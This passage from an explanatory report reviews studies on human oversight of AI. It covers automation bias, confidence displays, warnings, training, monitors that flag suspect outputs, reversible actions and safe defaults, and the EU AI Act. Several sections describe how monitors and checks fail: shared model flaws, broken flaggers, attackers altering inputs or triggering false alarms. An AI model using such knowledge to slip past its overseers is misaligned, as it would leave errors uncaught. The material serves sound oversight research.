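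Newer tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before the final review, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

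The assumptions group accepted flawed work less often than the what-if group, but neither group differed clearly from people who were given no questions. The paper's conclusion that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance is therefore too strong. The assumptions group had the lowest accuracy in the paper's adjusted analysis but the highest in the raw results. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the group given them accepted the most flawed work.

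*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Three designs that forced them to reflect failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. By contrast, *First Impressions* (2026) cites a diabetes-prediction experiment in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance on AI and improved accuracy. Forced reflection can evidently help, but nobody has shown which version will work on a new task.

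### Confidence displays

A confidence display could help people decide which answers to check when time is short. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right. The display marks 70 answers as sure, of which 95% are right, and 30 as unsure, of which 45% are right. Someone with time to check 30 answers would examine 16 or 17 of the 20 errors by checking the unsure ones, but only about six by choosing at random. The display fails when it marks a wrong answer as sure, and an attacker who has altered the AI's inputs may be able to cause this.

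Evidence from studies of people is weaker than this example suggests. *First Impressions* cites an experiment in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust. In the meal experiment, however, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that displaying confidence did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. This is possibly because people can use low confidence to identify which answer to doubt, but not to find the right one. If they can't check the AI's answer, their own guess may be no better.

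In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026) simulated 24,000 users, each making 1,000 decisions about an automated driving assistant. When the assistant displayed its confidence, reasons and uncertainty, the gap between trust and reliability shrank by 42.5%. Over-trust errors fell from 11.8 to 7.3 per 1,000 decisions and under-trust errors from 16.3 to 10.4, while decisions took 5.8% longer.

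These figures describe how the program behaves, and running it more times doesn't make its assumptions more realistic. Without a display, the simulated users' trust stayed between 0.43 and 0.52 over 1,000 decisions, although many of the students in the ship classification task learned from results alone. Given the simulation's average learning rates of 0.10 after successes and 0.30 after failures, trust in an assistant that is right 90% of the time should settle at 0.75 under the delta rule. The program therefore seems to have assumed that learning depends on the display, which is what Hani and colleagues conclude from it.

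The error counts are also hard to reconcile with the other results. Without a display, users followed the assistant in 17.6% of decisions, although it was right 73% of the time on average. They must therefore have rejected at least 557 correct recommendations per 1,000 decisions, far more than the reported 16.3 under-trust errors.

### Warnings when trust seems wrong

Software can also warn people when it estimates that they trust an AI too much. The chatbot testbed built by Ding and colleagues showed such people a message asking them to check the output carefully because the system could make mistakes. When this message was the only intervention, estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases (81%). It also stayed the same in 19 of 29 cases (66%) where estimated trust was about right and no message appeared.

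The message therefore showed no sign of working. This is weak evidence, because the study was tiny and anyone who read an answer more carefully but still accepted it would have seemed unaffected. A randomised trial in *Medical Education*, cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), likewise concluded that warning people that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fails. Alerts that interrupted people when an output looked suspicious worked better in the HAT-Lab experiment, but they depend on software that can detect the problem.

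Correcting the chatbot's answer made the chatbot more trustworthy, which narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust. In three of those cases, the person's trust also rose.

A system that detects misplaced trust can be wrong. In the testbed, the starting benchmark made every participant look too distrustful, and the message for overly distrustful people was that the system performed well and they could rely on it. In an emergency, this message could lead someone to dismiss a justified doubt.

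### Practising with failures

Training happens before an emergency, so it takes no time during one. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify its advice. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked poorly, but the study was too small to show reliably whether the training prevented such mistakes.

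*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of training in a later version of the simulated aircraft missions with a hijacked pilot. Each of the 30 teams had two participants and an experimenter posing as a synthetic pilot. The teams flew a 40-minute training mission, then five more missions of the same length.

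Ten teams received calibration training. Researchers told them that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. During the training mission the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told them to resend their message. Another ten teams received coordination training, in which the pilot demonstrated good communication by asking for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60 and passing on its own information sooner. The other ten had ordinary training.

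Coordination training made teams more likely to overcome the pilot's failures than ordinary training did (p = 0.024), while calibration training brought no clear improvement. Neither helped noticeably with equipment failures. Teams with coordination training also photographed targets faster than those with ordinary training. The researchers had expected calibration training to help with the pilot's failures and coordination training to help with equipment failures.

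The pilot's failures included two misunderstandings, which teams had seven minutes each to overcome, and a hijack, which they had ten minutes to overcome. Johnson and colleagues analysed these failures together, so the result doesn't show that the training helped teams catch the hijack. Teams could overcome a misunderstanding by repeating the correct information, and the coordination training had encouraged them to share information promptly. The experiment also didn't measure how often teams suspected a pilot that was working properly.

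After the last mission, teams given calibration training agreed more strongly than the other teams that they had trusted the pilot, though a longer questionnaire found no clear difference. The researchers suggest that the training had prepared people to expect failures. But by then the pilot had repeatedly misunderstood them and flown towards enemy territory, so their steady trust could also mean that they reacted too little to these failures.

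### Evidence that a person can check quickly

In the hardest mazes, highlighting the AI's path helped people catch its errors because it made checking quick. Other kinds of evidence are less dependable. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could increase reliance on a language model, while sources could help people reject its wrong answers. Both could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning from the AI increased over-reliance, while highlighting within the text made no clear difference. Written reasoning may give readers nothing outside the AI to check it against, whereas a source does, though they must read it closely enough to notice when it doesn't support the claim. Doctors in the dermatology experiment often gave up a right answer when they thought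 a citation supported the AI's wrong one.

A separate data source can contradict the AI directly, as the camera view did for drone operators and the runway lights did for airline pilots. This protection disappears if both sources share the same fault. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, warns that AI agents built on the same model or given the same information may make the same mistakes, so an agent reviewing another's code can systematically miss errors.

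Melo gives no data, but a simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 errors and an independent checker misses 20% of them, so 20 get through. If instead half of the errors come from a flaw the checker shares, it will miss all 50 of those and 10 of the rest. Then 60 errors get through, three times as many, and the code looks safe because the agents agree.

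### Monitors that send people only the suspect cases

An automatic monitor can save much more time by choosing which cases a person sees. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The monitor flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, so the person has 18 + 49 = 67 cases to read. If they recognise 80% of the errors they see, they catch about 14. Someone who skimmed all 1,000 outputs and recognised half of the errors would catch ten.

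In Anthropic's test, an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But the check made the decisions itself, so the test doesn't show how well people would judge cases that such a check passed on to them.

The main danger is that people stop looking at anything the monitor hasn't flagged. When British mammogram readers used an AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they worked unaided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. A better monitor could have the same effect on its users.

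Suppose the monitor in the example breaks and flags 30% of errors. The person then sees six of the 20 errors and catches about five, half as many as they would catch by skimming everything. The number of alerts falls from 67 to 55, which could easily look like an improvement in the AI.

Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs would eventually reveal the fault. A person who reads 50 per 1,000 and recognises every error will have found about four errors after 5,000 outputs if the monitor is broken, and at most one if it works. This check is useful over weeks but much too slow for an emergency.

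### Reversible actions and safe defaults

People can do some of their checking after the deadline if they can undo what the AI did. Melo argues that human review of coding agents is meaningful only if developers can see why an agent acted, interrupt it and reverse what it did. An error also does less damage if it can be undone. In the earlier checking example, if an error takes ten minutes to undo instead of adding 100 minutes of work, a check is worth 18 seconds of someone's time instead of three minutes.

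Even when an action is reversible, somebody must notice the error while it can still be undone, which is least likely when the failure is silent. Nobody can recall a missile that has hit its target or a medical record that has reached a stranger. There seem to be no experiments on whether reversible actions reduce the harm from AI errors.

Designers must also decide what the system does if nobody responds in time. Let p be the chance that the AI's proposed action is wrong, A the loss from taking a wrong action, and H the loss from holding back when the action was right. Holding back is the better default when

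p × A > (1 − p) × H

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete files. A wrong deletion might destroy 1,000 minutes of work, while an unnecessary delay might waste one minute. The agent should wait whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.1%. An air-defence crew faces a harder choice, because holding fire can also kill people. In the earlier Patriot example, about half of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft, so firing by default makes sense only if letting a missile through is worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft.

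The AI systems in the Pac-Man study and the study of manipulative interfaces went ahead if nobody responded, but neither study tested whether a different default would have prevented mistakes. Holding back by default also has a weakness, because an attacker who can trigger false alarms can stop the system from acting when it should.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

A person working with an AI may do no better than the AI alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, people with an AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

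The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On bird images, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

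The newest evidence gives no sign that people with an AI are catching up with the better of the two working alone, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the gap has not clearly grown either.

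Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update included a measure of the AI working alone, and the researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. These comparisons are exploratory because the studies also differed in other ways.

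A human check can be worth keeping even if it lowers average accuracy, because it may stop a rare disaster. Suppose that over 10,000 decisions a reviewer adds 100 small errors that waste ten minutes each, but has an even chance of catching one failure that would waste 10,000 minutes. The review adds 1,000 minutes of delay and saves 5,000 minutes on average. If the reviewer has only a 5% chance of catching the failure, the review saves 500 minutes on average and is no longer worthwhile.

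### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

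These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set new dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

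*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments give this criticism some support. Doctors trained to evaluate AI critically still followed flawed advice, and the chatbot's reminder to verify its output had no visible effect. Overseers who understand automation bias will still miss errors if their employer gives them too many cases to read.
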